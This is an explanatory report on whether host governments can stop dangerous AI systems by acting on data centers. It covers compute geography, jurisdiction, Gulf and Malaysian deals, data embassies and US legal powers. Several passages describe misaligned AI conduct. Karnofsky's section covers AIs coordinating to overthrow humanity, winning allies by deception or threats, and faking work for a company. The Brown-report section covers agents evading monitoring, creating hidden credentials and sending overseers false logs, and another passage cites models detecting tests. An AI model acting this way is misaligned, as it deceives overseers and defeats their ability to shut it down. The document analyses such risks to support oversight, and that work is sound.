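# Host-government power over data centers as a check on AI systems

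## Why might it matter that AI runs in data centers on national territory?

Advanced AI systems run on specialized computer chips, most of which sit in large data centers that can each draw as much electricity as a city. Each data center is on some country's territory, where it depends on that country's grid or fuel supply, its staff live under that country's laws, and police can reach it. A government that wants to stop an AI system can therefore act on the data center where it runs, besides trying to persuade the company that built it. This option matters most when the developer cannot or will not stop the system.

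Two governments may be able to act. The host state is the country where a data center stands, and the home state is the country where the company that owns or operates it is headquartered. Sometimes one country is both.

Much of the interest in host-government power over data centers comes from the fear of loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately direct or stop an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, concluded that the systems of late 2025 were not capable enough for this to happen, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. That judgment is now a year old, which is a long time in this field. Host governments could also use this power against a person who uses a powerful system for, say, a large cyberattack.

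### Chips, weights and megawatts

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the power, cooling and network lines they need. A traditional one draws 10 to 25 megawatts, according to the International Energy Agency's overview *Artificial intelligence*. A hyperscale data center, a very large one run by or for a major cloud or AI company, can draw more than 100 megawatts, about what 100,000 households use. The largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households. Data centers used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, and the agency expects their share to reach about 3 percent by 2030.

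Developers use "compute", meaning chips and their supporting equipment, for training and inference. Training produces a model. A modern model is a network of simple processing units, and what it has learned is stored in the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights as they process huge amounts of text, images or other data. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a file of numbers. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question, writing software or operating a computer on someone's behalf.

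A government that shuts down a data center during training leaves the developer without a finished model. Shutting one down during inference stops the work at that site, but anyone who has a copy of the weights elsewhere and enough chips can start the model again.

The number of chips needed depends on how many copies of an AI system run at once, since each copy uses processing time, memory and electricity. A personal blog post, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), roughly estimates that a server with eight AI chips can run about 15 "digital employees", each of which needs about 650 watts, including cooling and other overheads. On those figures, a million copies would need about 67,000 servers containing more than half a million chips. They would draw 650 megawatts, the capacity of six to seven 100-megawatt sites.

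Such numbers are too rough to rely on heavily, and *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, shows how widely they vary with the method used. It assumes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had enough compute for 10^25 elementary calculations a day. Dividing that by the 86,400 seconds in a day, and then by the 10^15 calculations a second that one common estimate assigns to a human brain, gives a little over 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's own method gave millions, though the group cautioned that current systems cannot do every task a person can.

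The counts are also rising fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the chip memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of leading models at once, or billions of copies of efficient open ones (the report is listed under *Economic impact of AI*). Ten days earlier it had reported that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If part of that fall comes from needing less computation per task, the same number of copies will fit into fewer and fewer buildings. A large AI population needs large facilities today, but that could be much less true in a few years.

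### Territory and nationality

Jurisdiction is a state's lawful power to make rules, judge breaches of them and enforce them. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, an entry in an encyclopedia of international law, traces its two fundamental bases to two features of statehood, a defined territory and a permanent population. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over all persons, property and activities in its territory. Under the nationality principle, it has jurisdiction over its nationals wherever they are.

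Companies have nationality too, though it is harder to determine than a person's. Many common-law countries base it on where the company is incorporated, and many civil-law countries base it on where the company has its seat. For some purposes, a state may consider where the people who control the company are.

If an American company operates a data center in Malaysia, Malaysia has a claim to jurisdiction because the building is on its territory, and the United States has one because the company is American. Malaysia's claim is among the most secure in international law. In 2021, a United Nations group of governmental experts affirmed that states have jurisdiction over the information and communications infrastructure within their territory.

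The two claims differ when somebody has to enforce an order. Ryngaert (2015), in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, explains that the rules on enforcing law are far stricter than the rules on making it. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not enforce its laws outside its own territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. A state therefore enforces its laws by arresting people or seizing property within its borders. Oxman states the corollary that a government may not send agents to restrain a person or property in another country without that country's consent. So Malaysian police could enter the building, but American police would need Malaysia's consent. Without it, the US government would have to give its order to the company and enforce it against executives and assets in the United States.

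Suppose the United States orders the site to shut down and Malaysia orders it to keep running. Ryngaert finds no settled rule for ranking two lawful but conflicting claims, although it may seem logical to give priority to the territorial state. Lawyers have also not fully settled whether the ban on enforcement abroad covers remote searches of computers in another country. The same uncertainty would presumably apply if a home state tried to shut down foreign servers remotely.

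Jurisdiction over a data center does not guarantee control of it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that several governments may assert claims over one data center, and that whether any of them succeeds depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. A host state might have an unquestioned right to stop a particular model and still need a foreign company's engineers to identify the machines it is on. Still, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, expect states to be better placed to impose rules on compute in their own territory than on compute elsewhere, where their rules are hard to enforce and other governments can challenge them. The United States has a large advantage by that measure, with roughly half of the world's compute capacity.

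### The leverage argument and Karnofsky's reply

Forecasts of powerful AI tend to stress how many AIs there will be and how fast they will run. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects several of these forecasts. In one, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, which would soon afterward run at ten or more times human speed. A government looks badly outnumbered and very slow by comparison.

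According to the leverage argument, AI systems stop when their chips lose power, however many copies there are and however fast they work, and people can enter the data centers and switch the chips off. An officer can do this without understanding the model or outthinking it. The buildings are not especially remote. In the United States, 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction lie within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) regard AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* they still call shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, for a system that has not spread beyond data centers.

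The best-known reply is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky was then an executive at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic. He supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity, and estimates how many there might be. If training such a system takes 10^30 calculations and running it takes 10^14 a second, the compute that trained it could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each.

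Karnofsky grants that the human ability to unplug AI systems would make things harder for them, but he does not think it "ultimately should be cause for much comfort", because a large population of AI systems would "likely be able to find some way to achieve security from human shutdown".

Karnofsky calls a secure base for AI systems an "AI headquarters". Most of his examples are more ordinary than server farms that no human can reach. The AI systems might use deception, threats or sincere promises to win over human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Or the systems might keep using a company's machines for their own ends while appearing to work hard for the company. Force matters mainly later, once a headquarters has enough destructive capacity to make people hesitate to attack it, although he also allows that AI systems already operating military equipment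 might defend territory or strike a deal with a government for its help.

In nearly all of these cases the equipment is still on some state's soil, where police could reach it, but the government either doesn't know where to look or isn't prepared to act. The deal with a government is the most difficult case for the leverage argument, because the host state's authority protects the system and other states cannot lawfully send their agents in.

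Karnofsky also concedes that if everyone could see that AI systems were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. This is why he thinks the systems would need a headquarters. He and the defenders of the leverage argument therefore agree that people could act against an openly hostile system in a known location. They disagree about how likely a hostile system is to show its hostility, and how likely people are to know where it runs.

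Karnofsky's essay offers scenarios but no measurements on this point, and he calls the appendix that sets them out speculative. Whether AI copies could run unnoticed depends largely on how many there are. By the blog's rough figures, a thousand copies need only 67 servers and 650 kilowatts, less than a tenth of what a small traditional data center draws, and an ordinary tenant could rent that without attracting attention. A million copies need 650 megawatts. No utility would overlook that load, but it might see only a large customer who pays the bills, so concealment would depend on hiding what the chips are doing.

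### What the argument needs

"People can switch it off" is shorthand for a series of conditions, and a government needs all of them.

1. It has to recognize the danger. Models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, so tests can miss dangerous capabilities.
2. It has to find where the system runs. Barnett and colleagues describe an optimistic case, with the system in a limited number of easily located data centers, and a pessimistic one, with many copies on consumer hardware or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). Tracking it down could then be effectively impossible.
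3. Some official needs a legal power to act. International law allows a state to regulate what is on its soil, but the state's own law decides which body may do what, as Oxman notes.
4. That official, and the politicians above, must be willing to use the power, quite possibly on ambiguous evidence and against a very expensive facility.
5. Someone has to carry out the order, whether that is the operator's technicians, the power company or the police.
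6. All of this has to happen before the system is running somewhere else. Once it runs in another country, a second government has to meet the same conditions.
7. The country has to bear the damage to everyone else who relies on the same machines.

This leverage can be no stronger than the weakest of these seven conditions. A government with troops ready has very little leverage if it does not know which building to enter, or if it knows the building but cannot get anyone to sign the order. If each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all seven would hold only about 48 percent of the time. If one had a 10 percent chance, the chance of all seven holding could be no higher than 10 percent, however likely the other six were.

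The conditions affect one another, which can help or hurt. An open attack by an AI system would make the danger plain, so officials would probably be willing to act and their orders would probably be obeyed. A system that quietly copied itself would give officials no reason for alarm while the time to act ran out. Waiting for better evidence makes an order easier to justify but uses up time. Shutting down every data center in a region avoids having to find the right one, but it does much more harm to other users, and the prospect of that harm will make officials less willing to act at all. Barnett and colleagues suspect that it may take an emergency before governments become concerned enough to consider a halt. By then they would have the least time to find the hardware.

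## Which governments host AI compute, and who owns it?

The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute, and American companies run much of the compute in other countries. Epoch AI estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Few governments could therefore stop a large AI system by acting within their own borders, and many of those would be acting on machines run by a foreign company.

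### The map of 2023

Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first attempt to map AI compute by country, using the public cloud, which is computing that any customer can rent. Cloud companies sell it by region, a group of data centers in one area offered as a single location. In October 2023 the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of six providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. In 30 of those countries, at least one region offered graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work.

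China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 to 22, but its chips were older. Eight American regions offered the H100, then the American company Nvidia's best chip for training. The only other region that offered it was in the Netherlands.

The researchers sorted countries by the best chip available in each. Those with the H100 or its 2020 predecessor, the A100, could host serious training. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries had these chips. The researchers called them the "Compute North", and all but India were rich countries of the global North. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had nothing newer than the V100 of 2017, which was slow for training but adequate for inference. The remaining countries, the "Compute Desert", had no public cloud GPUs.

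The researchers inferred from this that governments in the Compute North could intervene before a model exists. For example, they could require an audit of the data and algorithms before a training run starts, and so influence which systems reach the world market. Governments in the Compute South could decide which finished models run on local machines, but would have little say over how developers make them. Ten experts the team interviewed suggested why training and inference chips had spread so differently. A developer can send a training job to a distant region with little loss of performance, so companies concentrate training chips in a few places. A voice assistant responds slowly if its server is too far away, so companies put inference chips near users.

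The distinction matters less for an emergency shutdown than for regulation, because any country that hosts inference can stop the work done there.

The map was rough even when it was new, because it counted cloud regions but not the chips in them, a number that cloud companies treat as highly confidential. It also left out Google's own AI chips and companies' private clusters. The map is now out of date as well. It placed the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with three cloud regions and no GPUs, in the Compute Desert, and showed one V100 region each in Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. All three countries have since attracted large AI projects. The broad pattern of concentration has changed less than the positions of individual countries. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites a later Oxford analysis in which only 32 countries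 hosted the data centers essential for advanced AI development.

### Counting chips instead of regions

Epoch AI's newer estimates use customs records from Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips, to track where most of them go next, and add an estimate of China's domestic production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the results, puts the American share of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent, so the concentration is still increasing. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their total computing performance, because it relies on less powerful chips.

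The largest sites are even more concentrated. More than 60 very large AI data centers were operating or under construction in July 2026, and China had three of the top 60, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI reported in *AI data centers* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

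Counts of data centers are a poor guide to which governments host AI compute or who owns it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of data centers in the United States at 5,427, more than ten times any other country's, but a site like Colossus 2 and a small server hall for a regional bank each count as one.

Figures for China are the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted large AI clusters using Epoch AI's data and treated its Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

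Some of those chips probably passed through Malaysia. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap does not prove smuggling, but it shows how a government could believe chips are still on its territory after they have left.

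Even in countries with good records, nobody outside the industry has a full list of sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database of AI data centers covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. Epoch AI had not yet located the rest through satellite images and building permits. A host government has better access to permits and utility records than an outside research group, but it would need to compile them before an emergency.

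More countries may become important hosts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts in announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. These projects may not all be built, and the forecast still gives all countries outside the United States, China and Europe only about 11 percent of the world's compute at the end of the decade. Of the six countries, the UAE may have the best chance of finishing on time, since *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) ranks it with the United States as the fastest place to build. But Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment.

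### Location, owner and chip supplier

Ownership is at least as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

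It is a coincidence that the share five companies own (71 percent) is close to the share located in the United States (72 percent). The five companies also own machines abroad, and other companies own machines in the United States. Users may be in yet another country, because customers can use many large AI computers remotely through the cloud, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

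*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) sorts a state's connections to AI compute into three levels. The first is whether the data centers are on the state's territory. The second is the nationality of the company that owns or provides the compute. The third is the nationality of the company that supplies the AI chips. Most host countries have only the first.

Location, ownership and chip supply give governments very different amounts of power to stop an AI system. The host government has access to the building and its power lines, and can act within hours. The owner's home government can give the company orders, including about machines abroad. The chip supplier's government can refuse to license new chips, spare parts or technical help, which would weaken a data center over months or years but do little to stop a model running on chips the owner already has. The United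 States is strong in all three areas. China is strong in the first two on its own territory, and is trying to build up the third with Huawei's chips.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find a similar mismatch across the AI industry, from raw materials to finished services. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in the supply chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while production in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither headquarters nor production in a country establishes government control by itself.

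Some host governments are trying to regain domestic ownership of AI compute. The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter European ownership requirements for more sensitive work. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, expects higher costs and temporary gaps in capability as a result, and continued dependence on foreign providers for less sensitive work.

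### The study of 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often the host state and the operator's home state differ. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries, excluding the United States, and found 775 in 123 of them. They used an AI search tool, ordinary web searches and industry databases, and checked every entry by hand. The data run to the third quarter of 2024 and cover about $360 billion of investment, including projects that were only planned.

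For each project, the researchers looked for the operator, meaning a company that either ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects. Because a simple count gives the same weight to a small government server room and a multibillion-dollar campus, the researchers also weighted the projects by investment value, as a stand-in for computing capacity. By value, American companies operated 48 percent of all projects and 56 percent of those that sources described as being for AI. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of all projects by value, and domestic companies operated 11 percent.

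Weighting by investment makes sense but is imperfect, because a dollar buys different amounts of compute in different countries. Construction costs vary, and large buyers get discounts. Chinese projects are probably underrepresented, since information about them is scarce. The most serious gap is that 36 percent of the investment had no identifiable operator. The American share would be about 75 percent if those projects had the same mix of operators as the rest, but would stay at 48 percent if none of them were American. There is no way to tell from the study which figure is closer to the truth.

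Its definition of an operator also covers two kinds of company that can do different things in an emergency. A cloud company can usually see which customer is using which machine and can stop a single account. A colocation company, which runs a building where customers place their own servers, can cut the power to a customer's racks but may know nothing about the models on them. Equinix, which is on the researchers' list of American operators, is mainly a colocation company.

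Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's compute the American government might claim jurisdiction over, by location or through an operator. They took an industry estimate that 54 percent of capacity is inside the United States and added 48 percent of the remaining 46, which gives 76 percent. The 54 percent describes hyperscale data centers in general, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States. Using Epoch AI's figure of 72 percent instead gives about 85 percent. That is probably too high, because about 10 points of the remaining 28 are in China, where American cloud companies work through Chinese partners. Counting none of China's capacity lowers the figure to about 81 percent.

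The study found that few host states have a domestic company operating the machines. American companies were the only identified operators, by investment value, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa stood out for having more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Every AI project whose GPU type the researchers could find, in these four places and elsewhere, used American-designed chips.

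### What Gulf and Malaysian hosts control

Contracts for large foreign data center projects divide control of a site among several parties. One party may own the building while another runs the machines and another government sets conditions on the chips. A host government that wanted to stop an AI system could use only the control it had left under that arrangement.

#### Stargate UAE

OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 as a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, builds the site. Under the announced plan, OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate the cluster, which uses Nvidia chips.

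The chips need American export licenses, which gives the US government some influence over how the site operates. When the two governments announced the campus, the US Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centers and that the UAE had committed to align its national security rules with American ones and to prevent American technology from being diverted. In November 2025, the department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it meet security and reporting requirements.

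Even under these conditions, the site is on Emirati soil, so the UAE could cut its electricity or send in police without help from OpenAI or Washington. That would stop everything in the building. Stopping only one model would require the operators' help. The UAE also has less power to keep the site running against American wishes, because it would need the operators to stay and, eventually, more licensed chips.

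The site's owner is unusually close to the host government. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. That should make it easy for the government to get the building's staff to cooperate. But he would also have a large part in any security decision, and a shutdown would damage a business in which he has an interest.

#### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, in May 2025. Humain's different kinds of deals leave the Saudi government with different amounts of control. Humain agreed to buy Nvidia chips for its own data centers, starting with 18,000 GB300s. It also planned a joint "AI Zone" with Amazon that would use Amazon's cloud infrastructure and services. In November 2025, Humain announced a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's company xAI.

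In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized exports to Humain with the same ceiling as for the UAE's G42 and the same kinds of security and reporting requirements.

Where Humain runs its own machines, the Saudi government can have a company it owns stop a particular job, without police or a power cut. The UAE lacks this option at Stargate. Where Amazon or xAI controls the software, the Saudi government could still shut down the whole building, but it would need the foreign company to do anything more selective. Who holds the administrator accounts is therefore a better guide to a host's control than whether the state owns the building.

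#### Malaysia

Malaysia has no single agreement comparable to Stargate UAE. Amazon and Alibaba each run their own cloud there, in data centers they own or lease. Huynh interprets this as a hedge. If the United States or China threatened to cut off access, Malaysia would still have a provider from the other country. But both US and Chinese law may apply to data stored in Malaysia.

An American company can equip its Malaysian data centers with advanced chips far more easily than Alibaba can, because the United States requires a license to supply such chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data center is. But American export controls generally permit Chinese customers to rent cloud compute outside China, as Epoch AI noted in its work on chip smuggling. A Chinese developer might therefore run a model in Malaysia on American chips that it could not buy.

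Malaysia has taken some control of advanced chips. In July 2025 it announced cooperation with American investigations into smuggling and introduced a licensing system for advanced chips of American origin, according to the Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Hawaii. But officials cannot learn from permits for moving chips what is being run on them.

Malaysian authorities can cut off or enter Amazon's or Alibaba's data centers on their own. Having two providers might make them a little more willing to do so, since closing one would still leave the country with a large foreign cloud. But customers who built their software for Amazon's cloud would need time to move to Alibaba's, so the benefit would come slowly.

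Some owners in the region are harder to identify than these two. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Megaspeed International, which news organizations have described as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. The company imported $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. A host government can enter a data center without knowing who ultimately owns the servers, but it will not know whom to ask for technical help or which foreign government is likely to object. Norway has tried to solve part of this problem in advance. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that it made data center operators register with the government and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

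### Data embassies

A host can also choose to give up some of its authority by accepting a data embassy. This is a set of servers that holds another state's data under that state's control, with legal protection similar to an embassy's. The building stays on the host's territory, but the host promises that its officials will not enter or search it without permission.

Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first agreement of this kind in June 2017. Estonia runs many public services online and wanted copies of essential government records to survive an invasion or a major cyberattack. Its servers are in a data center that belongs to the Luxembourg government. The two states made this treaty because ordinary diplomatic law was written for embassies and their staff. Under the treaty, the Estonian premises are inviolable and exempt from search, requisition and seizure, and Luxembourg's officials need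 Estonia's approval to enter.

Luxembourg made only a limited concession, giving immunity to one friendly government for one known purpose. The servers hold that government's backups, which nobody would expect to escape control. Luxembourg also owns the building, so it could still cut the power from outside the protected room, although that would presumably breach the agreement.

Saudi Arabia has proposed a much broader scheme. In April 2025, its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation, which would create three kinds of hub. In a "private hub", which is close to the Estonian model, a foreign government would have a data center for its own use, under its own laws and an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In an "extended hub", a company approved by the foreign government could serve customers under that government's laws. In a "virtual hub", a provider in Saudi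 Arabia could host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi courts would help carry out that state's court orders.

The second and third kinds could cover commercial AI. If an American company ran a model in an extended hub under American law, and Saudi officials believed the model was out of control, they would still be physically able to stop it. Whether they could lawfully do so without American consent would depend on the final law and on the agreement between the two governments. If Washington agreed that the model was dangerous, the arrangement might help, because the company would already be under American law. If Washington disagreed or was slow to answer, Saudi Arabia would have to choose between waiting and breaking its promise.

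A host could avoid most of that problem by writing an exception into the agreement before any servers arrive. The exception could let the host's authorities disconnect a hub's power in a defined emergency while still forbidding them to search the servers or copy data. The guest's records would stay confidential, which is the main reason to want a data embassy. But the exception would make the agreement less attractive to an AI company that wants guaranteed uninterrupted service, so a country competing for investment might be reluctant to insist on it.

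## What legal powers could a host government use to stop a data center?

Officials need authority under their own country's law to stop a data center. In the United States, Congress has never passed a law for stopping an out-of-control AI system. Federal officials would have to persuade a judge or rely on a broad reading of a statute that Congress wrote for wars, sanctions or shortages. Singapore, China and the German states have broader emergency powers that could apply to a data center more directly, though nobody has tested them on an AI system.

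### The Brown University report

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, written for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut the electricity to an escaped AI system both quickly and lawfully.

Cutting the power is the last of six steps on an "escalation ladder." Each step is costlier and less precise than the one before, and each can fail.

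1. **Monitoring.** The developer, or the company that deploys the system, notices the problem. This fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching closely.
2. **Voluntary disconnection.** The developer or cloud provider takes the system off the network and cancels its credentials, meaning its passwords and digital keys. The system may have others that no human knows about.
3. **Model shutdown.** The developer stops the model, but copies may already be running on machines it does not control.
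4. **Facility shutdown.** The data center operator turns off the machines. An operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal but would take time.
5. **Forced network disconnection.** Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the colocation operator cut the site's connections. The government would have to reach many private companies, and one missed connection could defeat the effort.
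6. **Grid disconnection.** A utility, grid operator or government agency cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the site running, or the system may have compute in another country.

The first two steps have already shown weaknesses. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that AI agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and note that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

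A government would cut the electricity supply only after earlier steps had failed, which could happen in four ways. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it might be unable to act. The system might be using the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people responsible might not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would order a shutdown. Multiplying the odds of the four as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the risk of a complete failure.

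In the report's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model for private use, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

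Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system because they think officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. There is some precedent for this. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to do so, but by then the government had held the mills for most of eight weeks. A president who unlawfully switched off a data center could also lose in court long after the system had stopped. The law matters more when the danger is serious but less extreme, and a utility's lawyers have time to ask what legal authority supports the order.

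A host government may also find it somewhat easier to stop a data center in practice than its legal powers suggest. Colocation contracts commonly let the operator suspend a customer whose equipment is attacking other people's networks, so in the report's example, a call from the FBI might be enough to get the operator to act. The operator would probably still want a court order to protect itself against a lawsuit from the customer.

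### What US officials could use now

The table sets out the main existing powers. The speeds are rough estimates, and assume that officials have already found the right building.

| Power | Who acts, and against whom | Trigger | Likely speed | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Federal judge, at the Justice Department's request; the defendant and anyone acting with it | A valid legal claim and immediate, irreparable harm | Hours to days | Request to dissolve the order, normally on two days' notice |
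| Search and seizure warrant | Magistrate judge, at the request of agents or prosecutors; named premises and equipment | Probable cause linking the equipment to a crime | Hours to days | Request for return of property, after the seizure |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President; anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property with a foreign interest | Declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Same day | Federal lawsuit |
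| Communications Act, section 706 | President; radio stations and wire communication facilities | For wires, war or the threat of war | Same day, on paper | Federal lawsuit; claim for compensation |
| Defense Production Act | President and federal departments; companies in general | National defense needs | Days to weeks | Federal lawsuit |
| State emergency powers | Governor; people and property in the state | Declared disaster or emergency | Same day | State lawsuit; claim for compensation |

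Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if private firms will not act. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), a news account of their report, adds that a court order might take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. But a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and lawyers with their evidence ready might get one the same afternoon. The order can last 14 days, with one extension. Assembling the evidence would take longer, because the lawyers would have to show which machines the agent was using and what harm made the order urgent.

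Government lawyers would also need a legal claim. One federal statute lets the attorney general seek an injunction against ongoing fraud, and the Justice Department has used it against botnets. But the statute refers to a person who is committing fraud or is about to. In the Brown example, the agent's invoices look fraudulent, but the firm knows nothing about them, and an AI agent is not a legal person. The lawyers might instead rely on *In re Debs*, an 1895 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against railway strikers. The court held that the federal government could ask judges to remove obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail, even without a specific statute. It is unclear how far that reasoning would extend.

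The All Writs Act of 1789 allows federal courts to order third parties, such as a colocation operator that has done nothing wrong, to help carry out the courts' orders. The Supreme Court upheld such an order against a telephone company in 1977. A company can still cause delay by contesting the order. In 2016, Apple fought an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and about six weeks later the government dropped the case because it had found another way to unlock the phone. A data center operator would have a weaker objection, because turning off a customer's racks is a much smaller demand than writing new software.

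A warrant lets agents seize the servers, and a magistrate judge can approve one by telephone. Investigators need probable cause to believe that the equipment is evidence of a crime or was used to commit one, but they don't yet need to know who was responsible. The Constitution requires a warrant to describe what agents may seize, so a warrant for one customer's racks does not cover the rest of the building. Police may enter without a warrant if someone faces imminent serious injury. An attack on hospital equipment might meet that test, but extorting consulting fees would not.

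The president could act quickly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the act is designed for foreign threats. After declaring an emergency, the president can forbid dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If a Chinese company were renting the servers, an order could make the data center stop serving it that day. The president would have much more trouble using the act against an American firm running an American model in Virginia. The act also exempts "informational materials", and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. An AI company could argue that a model's answers, and perhaps its weights, are informational materials too.

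Export controls also have a foreign focus, and the administration has already stretched them. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order led to a worldwide shutdown because the company could not check every user's nationality.

Section 706 of the Communications Act, the power that sounds closest to an internet off switch, allows the president to close any "facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. The president can close radio stations in a national emergency, but can close wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. A rogue commercial AI agent would not clearly meet that condition unless a hostile state were behind it. Courts also haven't settled whether a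 data center full of AI chips is a wire communication facility, although the fiber lines running into it probably are. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authorities for forced network disconnection as ill-suited, untested or both.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a tool for getting companies to make things. The president can require a company to fill defense orders ahead of its other work and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A creative lawyer might argue that a department could therefore allocate a data center's chips or electricity away from a dangerous model, but no court has endorsed that reading. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress keeps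 renewing them.

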